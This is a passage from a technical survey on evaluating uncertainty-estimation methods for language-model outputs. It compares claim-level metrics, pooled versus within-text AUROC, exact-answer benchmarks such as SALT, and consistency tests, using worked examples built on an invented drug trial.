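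A strict judge may therefore be usable after researchers move its cut-off to match the physicians, provided it gives grades instead of yes-or-no labels and ranks summaries well. The drop in ClinTrust's AUROC from 0.846 to 0.695 suggests that the judge and the physicians may also have disagreed about which summaries were worse, though a change of cut-off can also affect AUROC. The preprint concludes that researchers should not rely on LLM judges for clinical summaries without human validation, and its figures support that.

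### Why the results are weak

Low scores on summaries could mean that the uncertainty methods are poor, that the labels are poor, or that the tests compare uncertainty with something it shouldn't be expected to predict.

Poor labels certainly play a part, but random labelling errors only shrink PRR towards zero, so they can't make a useful method look reliably worse than chance. Mean token entropy had PRRs of −0.41 and −0.33 on XSum with two different models, which random errors alone are unlikely to explain. Summaries generated with higher uncertainty probably tended to get higher quality scores.

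A difference between what the target and the uncertainty score measure would explain such reversals. Similarity to a reference partly measures whether the model selected the same facts as one human writer. The uncertainty score may be high because the model could include any of several good facts, or low for a fact that the writer left out. Vashurin and colleagues note that uncertainty about what kind of information to give may be irrelevant if the user cares only about whether the information is true.

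If this explanation is right, uncertainty methods should do better when a test compares summaries with their sources. He and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because they gave the same judge either the source or the reference and asked whether the summary was consistent with it. On Llama 2's summaries, 11 of the 12 combinations of method and dataset had a higher PRR with the source than with the reference. On GPT-3.5's summaries, only 3 of 8 did, but there the judge was grading its own output. Using the source removed some of the reversals, but most PRRs were still below 0.2, so the methods did not work well.

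These methods reach PRRs of 0.5 or more on trivia and often 0.3 to 0.5 on translation, but they seem to have a specific weakness on summaries. When the test checks summaries against the source, sequence probability's PRR is two-fifths to four-fifths of its PRR on question answering, while semantic entropy's PRR falls by more than half. This pattern would make sense if faithful summaries vary freely from sample to sample while misreadings repeat. Some of sequence probability's remaining success may come from copying the source.

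Using the wrong target probably explains most of the contradictions between tests, and this weakness of the methods probably explains some of the remaining low scores. The effect of labelling errors is harder to estimate because the tests with human labels are so small. The test by He and colleagues covered 100 summaries and four methods, and the clinical preprint had physicians' labels for 200 summaries.

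## Checking a long text claim by claim

Researchers often split a long text into claims and test the uncertainty method on those, because a reader can't tell from a single grade or uncertainty score which sentence of a page-long summary to distrust. Liang and colleagues consider claims a convenient unit because the probability of a whole output is often too coarse for judging correctness, and a single token is too small to carry a meaning.

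A language model usually splits the text into claims. The uncertainty method then gives each claim a score. A checker, either a person or another model, compares each claim with a source or a trusted document and labels it right or wrong. Evaluators then compute AUROC or calibration over claims instead of whole outputs.

Here is a three-sentence summary of the invented drug trial, with one mistake in it:

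> Four hundred people with high blood pressure took part in a twelve-week drug trial. Their blood pressure fell by an average of 12 points with the drug and 11 with a placebo. Nineteen people on the drug dropped out because of dizziness.

Suppose the model writes ten more summaries of the same report. A simple uncertainty score for a claim is the share of those ten that don't support it.

| Claim | Samples that support it | Uncertainty score | Does the report support it? |
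|---|---|---|---|
| 400 people took part in the trial | 8 | 0.2 | Yes |
| The trial lasted twelve weeks | 7 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Blood pressure fell by 12 points with the drug | 10 | 0.0 | Yes |
| Blood pressure fell by 11 points with the placebo | 9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Nineteen people on the drug dropped out | 4 | 0.6 | No |
| Dizziness made people on the drug drop out | 3 | 0.7 | Yes |

The wrong claim has a higher score than four of the five right ones, so AUROC is 0.8. The last claim is correct, but most of the samples leave it out, so the method scores it higher than the wrong one.

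To measure calibration, we can treat the share of samples that support a claim as the method's confidence in that claim. The four claims supported by more than half the samples have an average confidence of 0.85, and all four are right. The other two have an average confidence of 0.35, and one is right. The gap between average confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in both groups, so the expected calibration error is 0.15. A real test would do the same with thousands of claims.

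### FActScore and the biography experiment

This way of checking text goes back to FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023 to measure the factual precision of long texts. Its best-known use is on biographies. A model splits a biography into short facts and a checker compares each fact with the person's Wikipedia article. The score of a text $y$ with claims $c_1,\dots,c_n$ is the share that the article supports:

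$$\mathrm{FActScore}(y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(\text{the article supports }c_i).$$

FActScore doesn't include an uncertainty score, but researchers have borrowed its prompts and labelling procedure to test uncertainty methods. The broadest recent comparison of claim-level methods, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), uses both. Its instructions tell the grader to reject a claim if the article contradicts it or doesn't mention it, so a true but obscure fact counts as an error. Models are probably also less consistent about obscure facts. If so, the labels and the methods that compare samples both penalise these facts, which biases the test in favour of those methods.

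In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues extended semantic entropy to longer texts, using biographies. A language model reads the text and one claim from it, then writes questions that the claim would answer. The model under test answers each question several times, and semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning. For the claim about nineteen dropouts, a suitable question is "How many people on the drug dropped out?" Answers of nine, nineteen and twelve would give high entropy. Each question is about one fact, so a claim can't look uncertain merely because other samples left it out.

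That only works if the question has one right answer. Bouchard and colleagues tested the same approach on very small claims, and it did poorly. They illustrate the problem with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" is a natural question, but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model can give five different correct answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one answer, but the question reveals it. The full sentence, which lists all five professions, leads to a better question because the answer is the whole list.

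Farquhar and colleagues had split their biographies into larger pieces, each containing several of these small claims, and got better results, as Bouchard and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of claim size can therefore also determine whether an uncertainty method appears to work.

### A comparison of claim-level methods

Bouchard and colleagues used 500 biography prompts from FActScore and 400 new prompts for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They ran the prompts on five models, all now superseded: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote one main response and ten further samples per prompt. A typical response had about 5 sentences and 22 to 32 claims.

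The table gives the range of AUROCs over the five models, using the best version of each kind of method:

| Method | Unit | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from other samples | Claim | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Position in a graph of claims and samples | Claim | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Confidence the model states | Claim | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Answers to questions about the claim | Claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
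| Support from other samples | Sentence | 0.65–0.72 | 0.56–0.67 |

The first method is the one in the worked example, except that a small entailment model scores how strongly each sample supports a claim instead of giving a yes or no. The graph method links every claim to the samples that support it and measures how central the claim is. It needs about three times as many comparisons and never beats the first method by more than 0.01, so Bouchard and colleagues recommend the simpler method. They also found that using more than five samples hardly improved the results.

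The scores were more useful for ranking claims than as probabilities. On biographies, the calibration error of the simple support score was between 0.10 and 0.15. Some of the graph scores had errors above 0.6 because they aren't scaled to match the share of claims that are correct.

Selective prediction also works on claims. A program can delete the doubtful ones and have a model rewrite the text from the rest. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of the claims were correct. Deleting the most uncertain half raised this to about 90%, which is nearly two-thirds of the greatest possible gain. Bouchard and colleagues warn that the rewritten text may also sound more confident, because readers no longer see where the model was unsure.

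Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the five models that wrote responses in this experiment, and it also split every response into claims and graded them. To check whether it graded its own claims more leniently, Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade samples from four of the models. Each sample had 200 claims that Gemini had accepted and 200 that it had rejected. If Gemini had been more lenient with its own claims, GPT-4o should have accepted noticeably fewer of them than of the other models' claims. GPT-4o accepted 48.8% of Gemini's claims, compared with 43.8% to 50.8% for the other models.

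The two graders agreed well on claims (kappa 0.78 to 0.84) and less well on sentences (0.63 to 0.70). Random labelling errors shrink a method's margin over chance by the factor $1-a-b$. Gemini had accepted exactly half of each sample, so this factor equals kappa if GPT-4o was right wherever the two differed. On that assumption, correcting for the errors would raise the best AUROC for Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies from 0.80 to 0.86 for claims and from 0.68 to 0.78 for sentences. Noisier labels would then account for more than a third of the gap between claims and sentences. The correction doesn't cover errors that both graders make, and GPT-4o was itself one of the writers. Bouchard and colleagues checked the splitting by hand but not the grades.

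### When one error produces ten more

A model that makes an early mistake in a biography tends to write the rest to fit that mistake. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Rory Byrne, a car engineer and designer. Llama 3.3 70B described him as an Irish architect, then invented a firm, a landmark tower and two awards. All 11 claims in the text were false. Three of the model's five samples called him an architect, so a method that counts supporting samples gives that false claim a score of 60%.

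Their method, IUQ, adds questions asked outside the biography. When the researchers asked the model for Byrne's profession three times, it said "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. The model then estimated how far each answer contradicted the claims up to that point, at 50%, 100% and 100%. One minus the average is the claim's "faithfulness", here about 0.17. (This is faithfulness to the model's own answers, not to a source.) A penalty carries an early problem over to later claims:

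$$W(c_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big(1-F(c_j)\big)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)},$$

where $F(c_j)$ is the faithfulness of claim $j$ and $\lambda$ sets how quickly its influence fades. Fan and colleagues write the final uncertainty score as this penalty multiplied by the share of supporting samples. Taken literally, that gives a claim with no support at all an uncertainty of zero, so the experiments presumably combined the two in some other way.

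The experiment covered six models, using 50 people from FActScore and 50 topics from LongFact. Each model gave five responses per topic. Excluding refusals, the GPT-4o data consisted of 485 responses, 9,035 claims, 20,387 questions and 61,161 answers. GPT-4o labelled all six models' claims by comparing them with Wikipedia passages.

| Method | Biographies, GPT-4o | Biographies, six models | LongFact, GPT-4o | LongFact, six models |
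|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support from other samples | 0.732 | 0.833 | 0.705 | 0.723 |
| Graph method | 0.749 | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.714 |
| IUQ | 0.748 | 0.864 | 0.733 | 0.740 |

The extra questions helped a little on average, but IUQ uses about 47% more tokens than the graph method. Methods based on token probabilities did much worse. Perplexity, which Fan and colleagues could compute only for the five open models, had an average AUROC of 0.62 on biographies and 0.55 on LongFact.

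IUQ compares the answers with earlier claims. To test whether this mattered, the researchers used later claims instead, and AUROC fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, usually by 0.01 to 0.02. This fits their explanation that models invent details to match what they have already written.

In the GPT-4o columns, GPT-4o wrote the texts, split them into claims, asked and answered the questions, estimated the contradictions and labelled the claims. The Wikipedia passages used for labelling are the only thing that makes the labels independent of the uncertainty scores. If GPT-4o misreads those passages in ways that match its own errors, it will label as true the false claims it makes most consistently, and the uncertainty method will look better than it is. IUQ's AUROC on biographies was lower for GPT-4o than for any other model, so there is no obvious sign of this bias. But the comparison can't rule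 it out, because models make different errors, and Fan and colleagues report no human check of the labels.

Scores are also hard to compare when a method changes the text itself. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to state a confidence for each claim it writes. On a set of biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but AUROC fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676, and calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.189. AUROC improved on two other datasets. The trained model writes different claims from the original model, so the two AUROCs don't measure performance on the same task. If training removes the mistakes that were easiest to spot, the remaining ones will be harder to rank below correct claims.

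### Pooled and within-text AUROC

AUROC compares right claims with wrong ones, and those claims can come from the same text or from different texts. Amit and colleagues distinguish macro-AUROC, which pools the claims from all texts, from micro-AUROC, which compares only claims from the same text. "Pooled" and "within-text" are easier names to remember. With $u$ for the uncertainty score,

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=P(u_i>u_j\mid i\text{ wrong},\,j\text{ right}),$$

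$$A_{\text{within}}=P(u_i>u_j\mid i\text{ wrong},\,j\text{ right, same text}),$$

and ties again count as half.

Suppose a model writes two biographies, each containing five claims. Four of the claims are correct in the biography of a famous scientist, but only one is correct in the biography of an obscure footballer.

| Text | Scores of right claims | Scores of wrong claims | AUROC within the text |
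|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist (easy) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Footballer (hard) | 0.75 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.50 |

Within each text, the method does no better than guessing. It ranks the scientist's one wrong claim in the middle of the right ones, and the footballer's one right claim in the middle of the wrong ones. Pooling the ten claims gives 25 pairs of a wrong and a right claim. In 16 of them, the wrong claim is about the footballer and the right one is about the scientist, and the method orders all 16 correctly. It also orders 4 of the 8 within-text pairs correctly and gets the one remaining pair wrong. The pooled AUROC is therefore 20/25, or 0.80, which is above chance only because the method separates the two subjects and the model makes more errors about the footballer.

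In a test of normal size, very few of the pairs of right and wrong claims come from the same text. For example, a test might have 25 easy texts, each with 18 right claims and 2 wrong ones, and 25 hard texts, each with 2 right claims and 18 wrong ones. That gives 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs, of which only 50 × 36 = 1,800, less than 1%, come from the same text. A method that gave every claim in the hard texts the same high uncertainty score and every claim in the easy texts the same low one could not separate right claims from wrong ones within any text, but its pooled AUROC would be 0.90.

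Bouchard and colleagues' results suggest that this matters in practice. They also averaged the claim scores in each response and correlated the average with the share of its claims that were correct. For Llama 4's biographies, the simple support score had a correlation of 0.70 and a claim-level AUROC of 0.79. For its texts on science and geography, the correlation was only 0.09 and the AUROC was 0.67. The AUROC on biographies is probably high partly because the score separates people the model knows from people it doesn't. The science and geography topics had the longest Wikipedia articles, so the model's knowledge may have varied less from topic to topic.

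Pooled AUROC is the right measure for someone who has a thousand summaries and time to check a hundred claims from any of them. An editor who wants the software to highlight doubtful sentences in one document needs within-text AUROC. However, within-text AUROC can't be calculated for a text whose claims are all right or all wrong, because it compares right claims with wrong ones. The biography of Rory Byrne would be left out for this reason, although a user would want a warning about it. A test should therefore report both figures and the number of texts used to calculate the within-text one.

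### What changes for summaries

Neither Bouchard and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues tested summaries. Their models wrote from memory, and the graders had to find out whether the claims were true. With a summary, the grader has the source and only needs to decide whether the source supports each claim. A claim that the source doesn't mention is unfaithful by definition, which removes one of the problems with Wikipedia labels. The grader may still have to combine passages from different parts of a long document, and the entailment scorers described earlier are weak at that.

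Scores that count supporting samples are less reliable for summaries, because good summaries can include different facts. That is why the claim about dizziness looked uncertain in the worked example. By contrast, when a model writes a short biography from memory, leaving out a fact may indicate real uncertainty.

A score that counts only contradictions would avoid penalising that choice. On single claims, Bouchard and colleagues found such a score worse than the support score for every model and dataset. But when they averaged over whole responses on science and geography, the contradiction score correlated better with accuracy than the support score did for all five models. The models had been asked for "some facts" about a topic, so they could choose which facts to include, much as they can when writing a summary. The same comparison would be worth running on summaries.

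Checking claims one at a time also misses problems with a summary as a whole. The misleading summary of the drug trial, which left out the placebo result, would get full marks in a claim-level test. An omission produces no claim, so an uncertainty method has nothing to score.

Combinations of true statements can mislead too. "Nine people dropped out. Blood pressure then fell by 12 points" suggests that the fall came after the dropouts, an order that isn't in the report. A splitter that turns this into two separate facts drops the word "then", so checking each fact misses the error. Splitting also loses emphasis, because a list of claims doesn't show which one came first or took up most of the text.

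A claim-level test of summaries therefore also needs a label for each whole summary. The list of key points that Tang and colleagues used for completeness would cover omissions, and a question about the overall impression would cover misleading combinations of claims. The uncertainty method would also need to score the whole summary. Averaging the claim scores would be a poor choice because, like averaging sentence scores, it can hide a single wrong number.

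### Splitting errors and lost context

A splitter can introduce errors. If the text says that a drug "may" lower blood pressure and the splitter writes that it does, the checker will mark the claim wrong even though the writer made no mistake. Splitters can also skip a claim or leave more than one fact in it. Fan and colleagues mention the claim "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", which no single label fits if the year is right and the city is wrong.

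A claim can also lose the context needed to understand it. For example, "He won the award the following year" can't be checked without the biography it came from. Bouchard and colleagues told their splitter to replace pronouns with names, and two of them then read 410 claims from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, 13 couldn't be understood without the surrounding text, and the splitter had missed three claims. Those are good results, but encyclopaedic prose is unusually easy to split. A summary of a meeting, with opinions, reported speech and half-agreed plans, would be a harder test.

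Splitters also affect how much each part of a text counts. Bouchard and colleagues used instructions that include a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, split into eight claims. Three of these are that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If he hadn't held that job, one mistake would count as three wrong claims.

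### How much 1,000 claims are worth

Claims from the same text aren't independent observations, partly because they overlap and partly because a model tends to either know a topic or not know it. The 11 false claims about Rory Byrne all follow from one mistake about his profession, so we learn little more about an uncertainty method from them than we would from two or three.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If $n$ claims come from texts with $m$ claims each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between claims from the same text in whether they are right, then for estimating the share of correct claims they are worth about

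$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent claims. For 1,000 claims from 50 texts, $m$ is 20:

| Correlation within a text | Independent claims that 1,000 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 345 |
| 0.3 | 149 |
| 0.5 | 95 |
| 1 | 50 |

The loss for AUROC also depends on how similar the uncertainty scores are within each text, so it isn't exactly the same. But a standard error that treats the 1,000 claims as independent will usually be too small, which makes small differences between methods look more certain than they are.

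For example, Fan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.378 between IUQ's confidence and the correctness of claims in GPT-4o's biographies, with a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.402. The usual formula gives that interval if the 4,759 claims in the biographies are independent. But the claims come from 235 responses about at most 50 people. If they carried only as much information as 500 independent claims, the interval would run from about 0.30 to 0.45.

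Resampling whole texts gives a more realistic interval. With 50 texts, a program draws 50 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the AUROC from all the claims in the drawn texts, then repeats the draw and the calculation a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Each draw includes either all 11 errors about Byrne or none of them, so the spread of the results reflects how much the AUROC depends on a single text. If there are several responses about the same person, as in the tests of IUQ, the program should draw people instead of responses.

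This takes almost no extra computation, because it reuses existing scores and labels. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) does the same with questions instead of texts, and recomputes accuracy and AUROC on each draw without running the model again. To compare two uncertainty methods, the program should compute both AUROCs on the same draw and record the difference. An unusually easy set of texts then raises both AUROCs, so its effect on the difference largely cancels out.

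## Tests that avoid judging free text

Human labels for summaries are scarce and automatic ones are unreliable, so some researchers test uncertainty methods without grading free text. They use long tasks with exact answers, change the input in ways that should make errors more likely, or check whether a method's scores are consistent with one another. These tests have cleaner labels or need none, but they don't directly measure whether a method can find a bad summary.

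### Long outputs with one right answer

Amit and colleagues presented a benchmark called SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target) at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. A program generates each task together with its only correct answer, then compares the model's output with that answer one unit at a time, such as one entry in a matrix product. If the correct entry is 135, then 13 and −135 are both wrong.

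| Task | What the model has to write | Outputs | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | The complement of each letter in a sequence (A for T, C for G and so on) | 300 | 28,972 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix multiplied by every entry of another | 300 | 8,618 |
| Logic | The truth values that follow from a set of formulas | 400 | 8,410 |
| Word collection | All the colours, for example, that a passage mentions, in order | 300 | 6,000 |
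| Code | What a given Python function returns for a given input | 148 | 1,934 |
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 300 | 863 |

Some outputs are short, with fewer than three units per matrix product compared with about 97 per DNA sequence. The overall results give each task equal weight, so the 863 matrix entries count as much as the 28,972 DNA units.

Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. For many of them, the within-text AUROC for single units was between 0.45 and 0.7. The pooled AUROC was clearly higher for whole lines, such as matrix rows, than for single units. So token probabilities often fail to locate an error even when every label follows exactly from the rules of the task. This means faulty labels can't explain all the weak results on summaries.

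The best score for ranking units was the sum of the log-probabilities of a unit's tokens, which is sequence probability applied to a small piece of text. Stated confidence and P(True) did worse. The experiments didn't include methods that compare samples, such as semantic entropy.

Models that reason before they answer were more accurate, but their scores ranked correct units above incorrect ones less reliably. Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, only one of which was trained to reason. They report that reasoning raised precision (the share of units that are correct) by 78.2% and lowered AUROC by 23.3%, both in relative terms. A fall of that size would take an AUROC from 0.75 to 0.58.

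An appendix gives much smaller median falls, about 5% for models trained to reason and 2% for ordinary models told to think step by step. These would lower an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.71 and 0.74 respectively. A few very large falls could pull the average that far from the median, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. I would trust the direction of the effect more than the 23.3% figure.

The effect probably arises partly because the uncertainty scores cover only the final answer. A model that has worked out an entry in its reasoning mostly copies it into the answer, so it may give the entry a high probability whether the working was right or wrong. The errors that remain after reasoning may also be harder to detect. Both explanations could apply to summaries, since a reasoning model can misread the source while reasoning, before it starts writing the summary.

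Exact tasks also allow experiments that would be very hard to run on free text. In the DNA task, the right answer for one letter doesn't depend on the letters before it, so Amit and colleagues could change earlier letters in a model's output and have the model write the next one again. Corrupting correct letters lowered the chance that the next letter was right by 0.23 on average, while correcting wrong ones raised it by 0.12. This fits the idea that one false claim in a biography leads to others, although models may miscopy letters and invent facts for different reasons.

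### When an exact label is the wrong label

SALT compares units by position, so one omission can make everything after it wrong. Suppose the right answer is ATGCA and the model leaves out the T:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | T | G | C | A |
| Model's output | A | G | C | A | |
| Label | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | |

The model made one mistake, but its last three letters are all labelled as wrong. Each is the correct complement of the letter it stands for, so a good uncertainty method should give it low uncertainty, but the test penalises the method for doing so. An alignment algorithm that allows for gaps would match all four letters.

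Amit and colleagues tried such an algorithm and found that precision rose, especially on the logic task. They kept the strict rule for their main results because a correct number in the wrong place in a matrix is still an error. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but I think tests of uncertainty methods should report results with aligned labels alongside the strict ones. Even when a program applies a rule without error, somebody has to choose the rule, as with summaries.

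The main argument for using SALT to learn about summarisation is that it covers long outputs that are partly right and partly wrong. In the word-collection task, the model is even given a passage and has to return part of its content. Label noise can't hide a difference between methods, and models can't have memorised the answers because a program can generate new tasks.

However, the word-collection task has only one right selection and one right order, so if two samples differ, at least one of them contains an error. Summaries can select different facts and still be faithful, so a method based on disagreement could do very well on SALT and still flag faithful summaries.

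### Code and writing under constraints

Ielanskyi and colleagues used two tasks that give the model more freedom. In BigCodeBench, the model completes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the unit tests (short programs that check the result for particular inputs). In COLLIE, the model writes text that must meet constraints a program can check. Both tasks are hard enough that models make plenty of errors. The instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 met the COLLIE constraints 49% of the time and passed 35% of the coding tasks.

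Suppose the instruction is to write a sentence of exactly ten words that includes "river". These two sentences both qualify:

- The river froze early, and children skated on it daily.
- My brother once lost both his shoes in the river.

These outputs have almost nothing in common, so a set of samples like them would have high semantic entropy even if none contained an error. COLLIE is therefore a better test than SALT of whether a method can handle harmless variation. Its checker also needs no reference, so it avoids the mistake of the LLM judges that rejected valid outputs for differing from the reference.

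COLLIE doesn't test faithfulness, because the output has no source to contradict. A sentence can meet every constraint and still be false. Unit tests for code have a different limitation, since a program can pass them and still fail on an input they don't cover. Models can also fail both tasks in ways that have little to do with summarisation, such as miscounting words or using the wrong Python function.

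To compare rankings across tasks, Ielanskyi and colleagues borrowed the Elo system from chess. Each combination of model and dataset is a game between two uncertainty methods, and the method with the higher AUROC or other test score wins. If the methods have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that the first one wins is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

A rating lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one that the higher-rated method wins a comparison. Ratings can combine experiments that cover different sets of methods. However, a method gets the same credit for winning by 0.001 as for winning by 0.1, so a high rating can come from many wins by margins too small to matter.

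Sequence probability and EigenScore did well on code. EigenScore measures how widely the model's internal vectors for several samples are spread. Simple methods were competitive in many settings, especially outside question answering. P(True) didn't stand out on any task. The rankings of the methods changed between question answering, code and constrained writing, so there is little reason to assume that the ranking from any of these tasks holds for summaries.

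### Changing the input

Researchers can also avoid grading outputs by changing some inputs in ways they assume make errors more likely. Since they know which inputs they changed, they can check whether the uncertainty score goes up as it should. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested this with unanswerable questions and passages with shuffled words.

| Change | Assumption about risk | Example where it fails |
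|---|---|---|
| A question that the passage doesn't answer | Any answer is likely to be wrong | The model correctly replies that the passage doesn't say |
| A text unlike the training data | The model makes more errors on unfamiliar material | The text is unusual but easy |
| Shuffled words in the source | More shuffling causes more errors | The answer is a name that is still easy to pick out |

Unfamiliar text is hard to find because language models train on so much of what people have written, so Ielanskyi and colleagues use unanswerable questions instead. Some come from the second version of SQuAD, which includes questions written to look as though the passage answers them. The others come from Known-Unknowns, a collection of questions with no settled answer. But unanswerable questions can still involve familiar material. The SQuAD passages are ordinary Wikipedia text, and a model may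 detect with little uncertainty that the answer isn't there.

The shuffling test compares each passage only with itself. For every question, researchers compute the uncertainty at several levels of shuffling and correlate it with the level:

$$\xi_{\text{perturb}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Cor}\big[u(x_i^{(s)}),\,s\big],$$

where $s$ is the share of words moved and $x_i^{(s)}$ is passage $i$ after that much shuffling. Suppose the uncertainty scores at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. Only two neighbouring scores are in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.9. Comparing a passage with itself removes differences in difficulty between questions, which is a real advantage.

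These tests are also stricter than the principle they are based on. Ielanskyi and colleagues assume that uncertainty should be "not lower" for an unfamiliar or damaged input. A method that gives the original and changed inputs the same score satisfies this principle, but its AUROC is 0.5.

Methods ranked noticeably differently on shuffled passages than on all the other tasks. Averaging over tokens, as perplexity does, helped on shuffled text and hurt in almost every other setting. The length of the model's answer also very strongly predicted how much the text had been shuffled. Ielanskyi and colleagues leave the cause to future work. One possibility is that models write longer or shorter answers when the text stops making sense, which would favour any method that tracks length. A researcher who chose a method by this test would often choose badly for the other tasks.

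Tests on unfamiliar inputs exist for summarisation. Ren, Luo and colleagues developed their density-based method partly to detect such inputs, and Ielanskyi and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Vazhentsev and colleagues that covers translation, summarisation and question answering. These tests help someone who needs to know when a system trained on news has received a legal contract. They don't show whether a method can find the bad summaries in a set of a thousand, all of news articles, which is the usual problem in selective prediction.

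### Gaps and contradictions in a source document

To adapt these tests to summaries, a researcher could make small changes to a document instead of shuffling it. In the invented drug trial, nine people dropped out because of dizziness. The researcher could delete that number and ask for a summary that includes the number of dropouts, or add a later sentence that gives the number as nineteen. The uncertainty score for the claim about dropouts should then go up, while the score for the twelve-week duration should stay about the same.

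A simple statistic for this test would be the share of documents for which the score is higher after the change, with ties counting as half:

$$P\big(u_{\text{changed}}>u_{\text{original}}\big)+\tfrac12P\big(u_{\text{changed}}=u_{\text{original}}\big).$$

The test would need harmless changes for comparison, such as replacing nine with seven everywhere it appears. A method that reacts just as strongly to these changes is detecting the edit itself or a less predictable number, rather than the contradiction.

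This design keeps the long source, the freedom of wording and most of the freedom of selection. Researchers also know where the problem is, so they don't have to compare a whole summary with a whole document. However, a good model given two conflicting numbers may write that the report is inconsistent, or leave the number out, and low uncertainty would then be appropriate. Researchers would therefore still have to read the outputs to separate these from the ones that pick a number without mentioning the conflict, although this is easier than grading a summary.

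Whole-summary scores could even fall when they should rise. Suppose a model summarises the trial in one sentence and chooses one of five facts with equal probability. Semantic entropy is then $\ln5\approx1.61$. If a researcher deletes one fact and the model chooses equally among the other four, entropy falls to $\ln4\approx1.39$ because there are fewer facts to choose from, even though the source is less complete. The test should therefore use a score for the affected claim, or an instruction that requires the missing fact.

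Planted problems also cover only some causes of bad summaries. A model may make a mistake even when the source is complete and consistent, such as confidently changing nine to nineteen. A method that reliably detects contradictions in the source won't necessarily detect that kind of error.

### Consistent scores

Coherence can be tested without knowing whether any output is correct. The workshop paper *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, July 2026) starts from the conditions a number must meet to be the probability that an answer is right. Rewording the question or the answer shouldn't change the number. If the possible answers are mutually exclusive, their probabilities should add up to 1.

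Three methods were compared on short factual questions, mainly with Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba. In two of them, stated confidence and a version of P(True), the model is asked about its own answer. The third, SliCK, draws 16 answers and uses the share that agree.

The methods that ask the model to assess its own answers gave almost every answer a score at one extreme, usually close to 1. When the model had produced several different answers to one question, the sum of their scores differed from the expected total of 1 by between 4 and 5 on average. Six incompatible answers with a confidence of 1 each would give a difference of 5. Researchers can detect this serious fault without any correctness labels.

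But the same extreme scores made stated confidence look good on paraphrased questions, where it changed by only 0.025 on average. SliCK did worst on paraphrases, changing by 0.163, although it was the best at finding errors on the labelled questions. Its AUROC there was 0.825, compared with 0.559 and 0.596 for the other two methods.

Part of SliCK's 0.163 may be chance. If a model gives its most common answer half the time under both wordings, the shares measured from 16 samples of each will still differ by 0.14 on average. Matta and colleagues argue that sampling noise is not the main cause, because the differences grew from 0.438 to 0.508 across six models when they used 16 samples instead of 4. A simpler check would be to run the same wording twice and subtract the difference between the two runs from the result.

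The constant score described earlier under calibration also shows why passing these tests isn't enough. It gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, and 60% of the answers are correct:

| Test | Result for a constant score of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Same confidence for paraphrased questions | Passes |
| Same confidence for equivalent answers | Passes |
| Calibration | Perfect |
| Confidences in three different answers add up to 1 | Fails, because the total is 1.8 |
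| Separates right answers from wrong ones | No better than chance (AUROC 0.5) |

A method that fails one of these tests can still be useful. The probability of a whole output depends on its wording, so it fails the test on equivalent answers almost by definition, yet it is one of the better ways to rank answers to trivia questions. Equivalent answers must get the same score if a user wants to read that score as the probability that the content is right. Dependence on wording will usually make a ranking worse, but the ranking can still be useful.

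Another of the paper's tests uses two-step questions, such as "Where was the founder of this company born?" A second prompt gives the founder's name and asks only for the birthplace, and a drop in the model's confidence counts as a violation. A person whose beliefs are perfectly consistent can fail this test. SliCK had violations on 31% of questions, which Matta and colleagues treat as evidence that the model's beliefs are incoherent.

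Suppose, though, that the model is 95% sure the founder was Anna and certain that Anna was born in Rome. Its confidence in "Rome" should then be at least 95%. If the test reveals that the founder was Boris, about whom the model knows nothing, its confidence in "Rome" should fall. The model was wrong about the founder, but its beliefs were consistent. The 31% therefore includes ordinary mistakes about the first step as well as incoherence. The paper's test of whether the confidences multiply correctly has the same weakness.

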